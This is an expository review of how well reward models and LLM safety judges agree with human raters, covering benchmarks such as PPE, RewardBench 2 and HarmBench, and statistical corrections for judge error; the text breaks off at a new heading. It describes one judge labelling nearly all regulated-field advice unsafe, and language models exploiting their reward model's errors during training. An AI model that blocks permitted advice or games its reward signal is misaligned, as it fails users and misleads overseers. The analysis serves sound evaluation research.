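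Two studies from 2026 compare Beaver scores with the verdicts of a general language model. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* tests TUSA, a method in which a small supervisor model corrects a larger one as it writes, but only when the supervisor is confident. It uses the Beaver judges partly because they score helpfulness and harmlessness separately and are cheap to run. Researchers at the authors' institution rated 100 answers. Beaver agreed with their ratings 81% of the time on helpfulness and 87% on harmlessness, while OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed 79% and 91% of the time. With only 100 answers, each figure could be off by seven or eight points, so the results don't show which judge is better.

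They then used GPT-4 to recheck one comparison, between TUSA and an older method that checks every word. The figures are wins minus losses, as a percentage of all comparisons.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | +36.2% | −5.5% | +15.6% |
| GPT-4 | +25.8% | −2.0% | +17.6% |

Both judges rated TUSA more helpful and slightly less harmless, but the helpfulness gain was about ten points higher with Beaver. Ties may explain some of this difference. If GPT-4 had scored 30% of the pairs as ties and split the rest as Beaver did, Beaver's +36.2% would have become about +25%. But GPT-4's instructions discouraged ties, so this is only a possibility. The harmlessness result is too small to mean much, since −5.5% of 199 prompts is 11 more losses than wins.

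The overall figures are harder to interpret. Beaver's is close to the average of its other two figures, but the same average for GPT-4 would be +11.9%, so the printed +17.6% must come from a different calculation. The paper concludes that the small discrepancy proves that the gains are real, but one comparison on one base model can only support the direction of the helpfulness gain.

The two kinds of evaluation give more visibly different results in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. The paper trained small Qwen and Gemma models on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences together, with an adjustable weight for each. It plotted Beaver rewards against costs and reported that its method, RACO, gave the better trade-off across the models tested. It also used GPT-5.1 to compare RACO's answers with those of two rival methods. For the instruction-trained Gemma model, RACO won only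 47.59% and 45.78% of these comparisons with a helpfulness weight of 0.2, but 54.82% and 63.86% with a weight of 0.8.

The authors attribute this to GPT-5.1's instructions, which told it to consider both aims but put harmlessness first. When harmlessness had the larger weight in training, RACO's answers scored slightly worse than its rivals' on harmlessness and much better on helpfulness. The plot shows these differences separately and lets readers weigh them, whereas an overall win rate already reflects the judge's weighting. If the authors are right, the two judges could agree on how helpful and harmless every answer is and still favour different models.

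## How closely do helpfulness scores agree with people?

Dai and colleagues' unified reward model matched people's choices on 73.95% of test pairs, while crowdworkers agreed with one another on helpfulness 69.00% of the time. The model seems to agree with people more often than they agree with each other, which is possible because it can learn what most annotators prefer, while individual annotators have unusual preferences and make mistakes. This inconsistency also limits how accurate a model can appear on a test.

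### What disagreement does to the highest possible accuracy

Suppose that on every pair, each annotator has the same chance p of choosing the answer that most annotators would choose. Two annotators agree if both choose it or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 69% gives p = 0.81, so a perfect judge, one that always picks the majority's answer, would match a single annotator's label on 81% of pairs. On the other 19%, the judge would be marked wrong because the annotator departed from the majority. On these assumptions, the reward model's accuracy of 73.95% means it picks the majority's answer about 89% of the time.

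The disagreement may instead come from a group of very close pairs. If annotators all agreed on 38% of pairs and chose at random on the other 62%, they would again agree 69% of the time, but even a perfect judge would score only 69%, because random choices can't be predicted. Real data probably fall between these two extremes, so the ceiling is between 69% and 81%. For the single merged preference, where agreement is 61.65%, the same calculation puts the ceiling between 62% and 74%.

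These limits are rough for Safe RLHF because the agreement figures come from first-round answers, while the unified model's test pairs came from all three rounds. Crowdworkers could also mark pairs as invalid, which may have removed some of the hardest ones. However, spot checks were consistent with the agreement figures. Researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels they inspected, but fewer than 80% of the merged ones.

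Zhou and colleagues put the usual limit of human agreement at 70–80%. Collecting more votes makes an accuracy figure more precise, but it raises this limit only if several people vote on the same pair of responses. Using questions with checkable answers also raises the limit, but such a test measures whether a judge recognises correct answers, and people don't always prefer those.

### Human votes and checkable answers

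*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes both kinds of test. The first part has 16,038 human preference pairs, with votes from 6,120 people on answers from 20 models. The pairs come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful conversations and left ties out of the accuracy figures. The second part uses questions from five existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Language models answered each question 32 times, and a program checked every answer. A judge is right if it prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one.

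*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also relied on checks. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are real users' questions that earlier tests hadn't used. The checks depended on the subject. A program tested whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". For mathematics, the researchers verified every example by hand, and for factual accuracy, two language models had to reach the same verdict independently. Another 102 prompts have several right answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A judge does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly favour one right answer over another.

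*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) usually takes both answers in a pair from the same language model, GPT-4o, so a judge can't succeed just by recognising a stronger model's style. For factual questions, the researchers had GPT-4o insert an error into a correct answer, and people checked both versions. The researchers used automatic tests and known solutions to identify the correct code and mathematics answers.

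Zhou and colleagues' RMB benchmark relies on GPT-4's grades, on a five-point scale, rather than human votes or checkable answers. The researchers paired answers with different grades. In a sample of the helpfulness pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choice 75.4% of the time.

All four projects tested Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model from 2024.

| Test | What decides the right answer | Guessing | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Best judge in the paper |
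|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | Votes by users | 50% | 62.4% | 68.6% |
| PPE, correctness | Automatic checks | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| RMB, helpfulness pairs | GPT-4's grades | 50% | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| RM-Bench, average | Human and automatic checks | 50% | 70.1% | about 70% |
| RewardBench 2, average | Mostly human and automatic checks | 25% | 73.1% | 84.1% |

Only the first row measures agreement with ordinary users, and the reward model does much worse there than on RMB. RMB's labels come from GPT-4, which would produce a gap of about this size. If the reward model matches GPT-4's choices 78.1% of the time, people match GPT-4's choices 75.4% of the time, and the two sets of disagreements are unrelated, the reward model should match people's choices about 64% of the time.

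The RewardBench 2 score is also hard to compare with the others because the judge has to score the good answer above three bad ones. A judge with a 90% chance of getting each comparison right gets all three right about 73% of the time, if the comparisons are independent. So 73.1% on this test is a much stronger result than 73.1% on pairs. The best reward model, a newer Skywork version, got 98.4% on recognising on-topic answers but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

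The best judge on PPE's human preferences was a group of general language models voting together, and the best single reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%. These results are from 2024 and 2025, so we can infer little from them about judges built on the newest models. Researchers still use the tests, however. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests judges on RewardBench 2, and *AdaJudge* (2026) uses RM-Bench.

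### Why an accurate judge can rank models wrongly

Frick and colleagues also used each judge's choices to rank the 20 Chatbot Arena models, then compared this ranking with the one from human votes. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judge | Accuracy on human pairs | Rank correlation with human order |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.56% | 0.93 |
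| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.02% | 0.65 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 59.81% | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.62% | 0.95 |

The Skywork model had the lowest accuracy of any judge tested, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. Eurus was more accurate, but its ranking matched people's much less closely.

A judge whose errors fall evenly on two models still ranks them correctly, but a bias towards one model's style can reverse the order even when accuracy is high. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 55 of 100 prompts, and the judge is biased towards B's style. It agrees with people on all 45 prompts where they preferred B but on only 30 of the 55 where they preferred A. Its accuracy is 75%, but it chooses A on only 30 prompts and B on 70, so it ranks B far ahead.

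Zhou and colleagues found such favouritism when they tried using reward models to choose among answers from several large language models. The reward models tended to pick one particular model's answers, so the researchers dropped the comparison as unreliable.

Ranking accuracy therefore isn't enough to compare models. An evaluator also needs to know whether the judge's errors are related to differences between the models, such as the length of their answers.

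### What the reward responds to

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate which features of a text raise its reward. They studied the 160,800 preference pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which also supplied the judge for the OPT-350M comparison.

They first had GPT-4 Turbo label every text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, are features that training was supposed to reward. The other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, are ones that a reward model might learn to reward by accident. The team then fitted a linear regression:

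reward = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error

Each f is 1 if the text has a feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each β estimates how many points that feature adds when the others stay the same. Each pair has its own constant α, which accounts for the arbitrary offset in scores for its prompt.

Harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, and eloquent texts scored 0.81 points higher than plain ones, with rewards ranging from −8.5 to 6.2. In an earlier version of the reward model, which OpenAssistant hadn't yet trained on this dataset of preferences, the differences were −0.85 and 1.40. This training therefore reversed the effect of harmlessness and roughly halved the effect of eloquence.

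The trained model disagreed with the human choice in 26% of the pairs, even though its developers had trained it on this dataset. In 18% of all pairs, it disagreed both before and after training. In another 8%, it agreed before training but not after.

Many of these cases may reflect problems with the human labels more than with the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo's labels showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two texts in 73% of pairs. When the labels did show a difference, they supported the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times, but in only 34% of the pairs that it got wrong both times. Revel and colleagues also checked pairs by hand and found that the two texts were often indistinguishable. But agreement between GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model doesn't prove that people chose badly, because two language models can make the same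 mistake.

The team also tested how stable the rewards were when a text's style changed. They had a small language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone, and used a text-similarity model to check that the meaning stayed close to the original. The share of pairs scored in line with the human choice fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they examined, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by a factor of 1.13 if the preferred text became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 if the rejected text became more positive.

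These effects are small. A factor of 1.13 would raise a 10% risk to about 11%. The sample had around 1,600 pairs, so chance alone could move the agreement rate by a percentage point or two. Still, cheerfulness wouldn't affect the scores of a reward model that measured only helpfulness and harmlessness. Tests that perturb only the prompt and keep the answers the same measure something different.

### Length and style

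Length has a larger measured effect. The rule "always choose the longer answer" matches Chatbot Arena votes 59.81% of the time, which is better than five of the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested. People tend to vote for longer answers, so a reward model that favours length is partly reproducing a real preference. But length doesn't help identify correct answers. The same rule is right only 46% of the time on PPE's correctness pairs, and 31% of the time on the coding pairs.

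To see how far judges depend on length, Frick and colleagues looked separately at the pairs in which people voted for the shorter answer.

| Judge | All human pairs | Pairs where people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.28% | 62.65% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.56% | 55.81% |
| GPT-4o as LLM judge | 67.71% | 52.74% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.02% | 39.81% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.92% | 39.23% |

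Some decline is expected, because these pairs exclude every case in which people preferred the longer answer. But Eurus and Starling fall well below 50%, so they usually chose the longer answer even when people had rejected it. This preference probably helps explain why Eurus did poorly at ranking the 20 models, since a model that writes long answers would gain from it on nearly every prompt.

RM-Bench measures the combined effect of length and formatting. Liu and colleagues wrote each correct answer and each incorrect answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown headings, lists and bold type. Each prompt therefore gives nine comparisons. The two answers have the same style in three of them, the correct answer is more elaborate in three, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in three. When the incorrect answer was more elaborate, a leading Skywork reward model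 was right only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

In one example, a correct one-sentence answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and gets a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the reward only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raises the reward to 4.66, a much larger change than the error caused.

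In the hard comparisons, the difference in length is extreme for factual questions, where concise answers average 40 tokens and detailed ones several hundred. A user who didn't notice the longer answer's error might also prefer it, so a score below 50% is clearer evidence that a reward model fails to put correctness first than that it disagrees with people. The Beaver reward model may be especially prone to this weakness, because its annotators ranked answers without regard to correctness.

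Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, froze several reward models and trained a small classifier on each to predict labels such as "helpful" or "verbose" from the model's internal representation of an answer. For helpfulness, the classifiers scored between 63% and 75% on most reward models, compared with 60% to 66% on ordinary language models with no reward training. Scores for verbosity were higher, at around 80%, but this may not mean that reward models represent length more clearly than helpfulness. Three quite different reward models got exactly 82.2%, as would happen if their classifiers always chose the more common label. The method also shows only what information a reward model contains, and the final score may not depend on that information.

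### Models trained against their own judge

A reward model's errors matter most when answers are selected for their high scores. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores two points above average is then only one point better on average, and the other point is error. Errors average out in a random sample of answers, but they are mostly positive among the highest-scoring ones.

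RLHF repeats this kind of selection many thousands of times. In the simple example, quality still rises, but by less than the score does. In practice, quality can also fall if training finds answers that the reward model badly overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Revel and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton as evidence that it can degrade performance.

Frick and colleagues did no training, but had reward models choose the best of up to 32 answers to each question. A larger set of answers is more likely to include a correct one, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model overrates. On the coding questions, many reward models' choices got worse as the number of answers grew.

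Their larger experiment tested how real users judged language models trained with different reward models. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored all the answers. For each reward model, the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama to prefer the answers that reward model had scored highest. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

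The original model had an Arena score of 1178, on a scale similar to Elo. Five of the nine trained copies scored between 1189 and 1216, and the best would beat the original about 55% of the time. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, so users saw no improvement. Each copy had learned to give answers that its own reward model scored highly, so the reward model scores probably rose for all nine.

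One of the four unsuccessful reward models was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had ranked the 20 Arena models almost perfectly. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on human preference pairs best predicted how well training would work, while rank correlation barely predicted it. A reward model can therefore be good at comparing models that weren't trained with it and still be a poor guide for training a new one. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from nine reward models, one base model and one training method.

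*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) called it an open question whether a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs predicts the result of training. Malik and colleagues later found that the answer depends on how the reward model is used. When they had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers, the quality of the choices had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 scores. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results if they came from the same family as the language model and had learned from similar prompts. Even top-scoring reward models from a different family often failed to improve the language model.

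A reward model from the language model's own family seems to work better in training, but evaluation needs a judge whose errors the language model hasn't learned to exploit. Switching to another reward model for evaluation helps only if it makes different errors, and two reward models trained on the same rankings are likely to share many errors. Beaver's evaluation has this weakness because its unified reward model shares preference data with the reward models used in training.

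*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticises the usual assumption that any difference between a reward model and the true reward does harm, and argues that errors affect training in different ways. Ranking accuracy counts all errors equally, even though overrating a kind of answer that the language model never gives does no harm, while overrating one that it can easily learn to give could spoil the whole training run.

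Huo and colleagues tried to detect unreliable rewards as they arise. Their method measures how close a new answer's internal representation is to those of answers with known labels. A large distance is taken as a sign that the reward may not reflect the quality being scored. Using this method during alignment raised the language model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, by 5.2 points over their baseline. The gain suggests that at least some high rewards were misleading and couldn't be identified from the reward alone.

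## How closely do harmlessness scores agree with people?

Dai and colleagues' unified cost model had a ranking accuracy of 70.44%, and the sign of its cost matched the crowdworkers' safe or unsafe label for 85.83% of answers. The crowdworkers' own 66.53% agreement on safety is probably for the harmlessness rankings rather than the labels, because the paper compares it with agreement on a single overall preference.

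By the same calculation as for helpfulness, even a perfect judge would match only 67% to 79% of individual rankings, so matching 70.44% is not far from the limit.

### Why labels are easier to predict than rankings

A cost model only has to score an answer on the right side of zero to label it correctly, and many answers are far from zero. But ranking may involve comparing two polite refusals, or two sets of dangerous instructions, where the difference is small and people often disagree about it.

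Suppose a cost model orders 90% of pairs correctly when one answer is safe and the other unsafe, but only 60% when both have the same label. If a third of the pairs are of the first kind, its overall ranking accuracy is 70%, even though it rarely ranks an unsafe answer as safer than a safe one.

Mixed pairs can be scarcer than that. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini label both answers in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. It labelled the preferred, supposedly safer answer unsafe in 82.2% of the pairs. Only 16.0% had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. A judge trained only on such rankings would learn to pick the less harmful of two unsafe answers, but not to recognise a safe one.

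The cost models from the separate rounds of Beaver's training show the same gap between labels and rankings.

| Test accuracy of the cost model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

Ranking accuracy barely changed between rounds, but label accuracy fell by about ten points after the first round. Borderline answers may have become more common because the later rounds used red-teaming prompts and a model that already had some safety training.

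### False alarms and missed harm

A single accuracy figure combines false alarms, which raise a measured harm rate, with missed harm, which lowers it. Suppose half the answers in a test set are harmful and a cost model labels 85.83% of the answers correctly. A language model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time will appear to give them about 32% of the time if all the cost model's errors are false alarms, but only about 4% of the time if they are all missed harm.

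Evaluators therefore report more specific measures. Precision is the share of answers labelled harmful that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of safe answers that the judge labels harmful.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured the precision and recall of four automated judges on 596 answers from HarmBench, a test of whether language models comply with harmful requests. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao took the majority label as correct. The judges were HarmBench's own safety classifier and three small open language models, each instructed to reply "Yes" if the answer complied with the harmful request. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures.

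| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of the 596 labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.6% | 3% |

People labelled 45% of the answers harmful, while the rate reported for the same answers ranged from 3% to 53% depending on the judge. A judge with high precision can still get this rate wrong. Qwen2.5-7B was correct on 94% of the answers it flagged, but it flagged fewer than a fifth of the harmful ones.

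The comparison favours the classifier because the project that built it also made the validation set. Gao also didn't tune the instructions for the three language models, which are all small and from 2024. Their low recall isn't typical of LLM judges.

### What 93% agreement depends on

Larger LLM judges can agree with people much more closely. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to measure the harm rates of the models they trained, and checked its labels against human ones on 200 answers. Two of the authors labelled every answer without seeing which model had written it or how any judge had labelled it, then settled their disagreements.

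| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 (safety classifier) | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.0% |

The top two models are only four answers apart, which could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the four, came last, so a newer model's judgments aren't necessarily closer to a particular team's idea of harm.

These percentages also depend on how the researchers drew the sample. To avoid a sample of mostly safe answers, they took 100 answers that GPT-4o-mini had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe. People disagreed with one of the unsafe labels and 13 of the safe ones. The sample therefore gives a direct estimate of the unsafe label's precision, 99%, but it can't give recall for a set with a different balance of labels.

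For example, suppose GPT-4o-mini labels 100 of 1,000 answers unsafe. If each label is wrong as often as it was in the sample, 99 of those answers are harmful, and so are 117 (13%) of the other 900. The true harm rate is then 21.6%, more than double the measured 10%, and recall is only 46%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a well-trained model, because many of its answers labeled safe will be plain refusals. Still, a measured harm rate can be far off even when agreement on a balanced sample is 93%.

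The paper's main result is a 13.6-point difference in average harm rate, which GPT-4o-mini put at 23.5% after standard training and 9.9% after Kumar and colleagues' method. Kumar and colleagues argue that the true difference is larger, because GPT-4o-mini misses some harmful answers and will miss more from the model that gives more of them. That holds if GPT-4o-mini finds the same share of harmful answers from both models. If instead 13% of the answers it labels safe are harmful for both models, the true difference is only 11.7 points. The pooled sample doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

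None of these studies tested the Beaver cost model, and accuracies measured on different sets of answers can't be ranked against one another. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* comes closest to a direct comparison, but its check of 100 answers was too small to show whether Beaver or GPT-4o was more accurate.

### When judges disagree with each other

Raw agreement can be high by chance. If two judges each label 95% of answers safe at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

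kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In Gao's data, Qwen2.5-3B agreed with people on 57.1% of answers. But people labelled 45% of the answers harmful and Qwen labelled 3%, so chance alone would give 54.4% agreement, and kappa is only 0.06. The HarmBench classifier has 90.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.80. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a panel of judges, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that allows for missing labels.

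In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) had a panel of seven judges label about 563,000 answers. The panel included two Llama Guard classifiers and several LLM judges with instructions from published safety tests. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.232. If half of all labels had been "harmful", two judges would have agreed on an average answer only about 62% of the time. Agreement varied widely between pairs. The judges based on SorryBench and AILuminate had a kappa of 0.668, while StrongREJECT and a Claude judge had 0.033.

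Jeon and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different ideas of harm. StrongREJECT scores how far an answer complies with a harmful request, whereas Llama Guard checks the answer against a list of harm categories. The two could disagree about an answer that agrees to help but gives useless instructions.

The team then kept only answers that every judge had labelled safe or at least five had labelled harmful. This removed 45.4% of the data and raised kappa to 0.805. Kappa was almost certain to rise because the filter removed the answers on which the judges disagreed, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are right. The study's held-out labels can't be used to check them either, because they describe the prompts, not the answers. A safe refusal of a dangerous request would still have "harmful" as its reference label.

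Disagreement also depends on the question. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six LLM judges to assess GPT-4o-mini's responses by answering yes or no on six criteria. The responses were to 300 prompts about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 about violence, crime and other overt harms. The table shows agreement between the judges in English.

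| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Overt harm: raw agreement | Overt harm: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe? | 73.77% | −0.04 | 91.95% | 0.60 |
| Helpful? | 90.14% | 0.19 | 90.19% | 0.78 |
| Refuses? | 99.77% | 0.40 | 95.47% | 0.90 |
| Warns the user? | 82.20% | 0.13 | 80.63% | 0.52 |
| Explains its decision? | 77.07% | 0.54 | 77.23% | 0.52 |
| Culturally sensitive? | 85.36% | 0.19 | 53.75% | 0.03 |

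On helpfulness, the judges agreed about 90% of the time in both sets, but alpha was 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for overt harm. They labelled nearly all the advice helpful, so most of their agreement on it would be expected by chance. Very uneven labels can also make alpha understate the judges' reliability, which is why Vishnubhotla and colleagues report both figures.

Much of the problem with judging the safety of advice came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which used a different standard. It labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. If five judges label every answer safe and a sixth labels every answer unsafe, 10 of the 15 pairs of judges still agree, so raw agreement is 67% even though no judge distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones.

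The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show whether Haiku or the other judges were right. Averaging the scores of such a panel would mostly hide the disagreement. An evaluator first has to decide whether unqualified financial advice counts as harm, then choose a judge that applies that definition.

### How judge errors distort a harm rate

Let θ be the true share of a language model's answers that are harmful. A judge's harm rate, p, contains the harmful answers it detects plus its false alarms:

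p = recall × θ + false-positive rate × (1 − θ)

With the HarmBench classifier's recall of 0.974 and false-positive rate of 0.16, a model with 5% harmful answers gets

p = 0.974 × 0.05 + 0.16 × 0.95 = 0.20

If 5% of a model's answers were harmful, the measured rate would be 20%, four times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flagged answers would be safe. A model with 10% harmful answers would have a measured rate of 24%. Halving the true rate from 10% to 5% would therefore reduce the measured rate by only a sixth.

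Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the 596 answers, this turns 53% into 44%, close to the true 45%. But precision depends on how common harmful answers are. For the model with 5% harmful answers, precision falls to about 0.24, because there are many more safe answers that the judge can wrongly flag. Multiplying that model's reported rate of 20% by the published precision of 0.835 gives 17%, more than three times the true rate.

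A better correction solves the equation for θ:

θ = (p − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Here the formula gives (0.20 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16), or 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

### How precise is the corrected rate?

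The correction needs a calibration set, a sample of answers with both human and judge labels, and errors in that sample carry over into the result. The false-positive rate of 0.16 comes from 326 safe answers, so its margin of error is about four percentage points. After correction, the harm rate of 5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0% to 10%, however many answers the judge labels. If people instead labelled 596 of the tested model's answers and the evaluator used only those labels, the interval would be about 3% to 7%. The correction saves labour when a suitable calibration set already exists, but when harm is rare and the judge's false-positive rate is high, it can be less precise than using human labels alone.

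*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a test of whether a model's harm rate is below a chosen limit. If the limit is 10%, a model exactly at the limit would have a measured rate of 24% with the HarmBench classifier. Allowing for sampling error in the calibration set and in 10,000 judged answers lowers the pass mark to about 21%, which corresponds to a true harm rate of about 6%. A model with 8% harmful answers would usually fail, although it is within the limit. In experiments on SafeRLHF and other datasets, Feng and colleagues found a large gap between this test and an ideal version with known error rates.

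The formula divides by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, so it becomes unstable when the two are close. For Qwen2.5-3B, the difference is only 0.053, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a 19-point error in the corrected rate. The formula can also give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue were below zero because the judge's false-positive rate was estimated from three labels.

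When a judge with low recall finds nothing, the model could be safe or the judge could be missing almost everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught about a fifth of the problems in customer transactions, and concludes that a measured rate of 0% can't put any limit on the true rate without human labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's bias without estimating its recall or false-positive rate. The judge labels every answer, and people label a random sample of them. The evaluator estimates the judge's overall bias from the difference between the human and judge rates in the sample, then removes it from the judge's rate for all the answers.

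For example, a judge labels 20.0% of 10,000 answers harmful. People label a random 400 of them and find 5.0% harmful, while the judge labels 20.5% of the same 400 harmful. The judge's rate is 15.5 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 15.5 points from 20.0% gives an estimate of 4.5% for all 10,000 answers.

With a noisy judge, this subtraction can add more error than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

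estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in sample)

At λ = 1 this is the original method, and at λ = 0 it ignores the judge. For the HarmBench classifier and a true harm rate of 5%, the best λ is about 0.24, which changes the estimate in the example to 4.9%. Adding the judge's labels then narrows the interval about as much as collecting 25% more human labels would. At λ = 1, they would make the interval about two thirds wider than with human labels alone. When 45% of answers are harmful, as in Gao's set, the same classifier helps about as much as having nearly three times as many human labels. An automatic judge therefore helps least with models that are already fairly safe.

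The method depends on people checking a random sample of answers. If an evaluator has them check only suspicious-looking answers and doesn't correct for that choice, the estimate of the bias will be wrong. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation also assume that earlier results don't influence which answers people label next, though newer versions relax this assumption.

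When human labels are scarce, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. This introduces some bias but makes the estimates steadier. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%.

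### When the error rates change

A judge's recall and false-positive rate depend on the prompts and answers it is tested on. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that an evaluator can reuse the Rogan-Gladen calibration for another language model only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on that model's answers. PPI++ instead requires human labels for each model tested.

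An audit by Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, shows that the assumption can fail badly. They studied office assistants that can draw on a memory of earlier tasks, and used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to detect unsafe replies, such as ones that leaked another person's details. For each of 855 messages, a human annotator checked Claude's labels on two replies, one written without memory and one with it. The percentages are calculated from their counts.

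| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the annotator | 9.7% | 20.7% |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Judge's recall | 95% | 99% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 4.5% | 16.5% |

Memory made the assistants less safe, but the judge overstated the increase in unsafe behavior, reporting 20 points when it was 11. Even careful calibration of the judge on the assistants without memory would not have fixed this, because applying those error rates to the results with memory only lowers the unsafe rate from 33.6% to 32%, which is still 11 points too high.

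Many of the false positives came from ordinary office work. When a student asked about his graduation status, for example, the judge flagged his own academic record as a leak. For replies with memory, the false-positive rate was about 1% on emails from the energy company Enron, 17% on messages to a medical practice and 29% on messages to a university registrar. A correction based on the average of these rates would be inaccurate for all three groups.

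Prediction-powered inference would work here if people labelled a random sample from each condition. It fails in the same way if an evaluator estimates the judge's bias on one set of prompts and subtracts that bias from results on another set.

The same problem can arise when only the wording of the prompts changes. Suppose a language model gives 5% harmful answers to both clean and misspelt prompts, but misspellings raise the judge's false-positive rate from 16% to 20%. The measured harm rate then rises from 20% to 24%. Correcting both measured rates with the judge's error rates on clean prompts gives 5% and nearly 10%, so the model appears to become nearly twice as harmful although its behaviour hasn't changed. To rule this out, people have to label answers to the misspelt prompts too.

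## What happened to the scores when prompts were misspelt, reordered or reworded?

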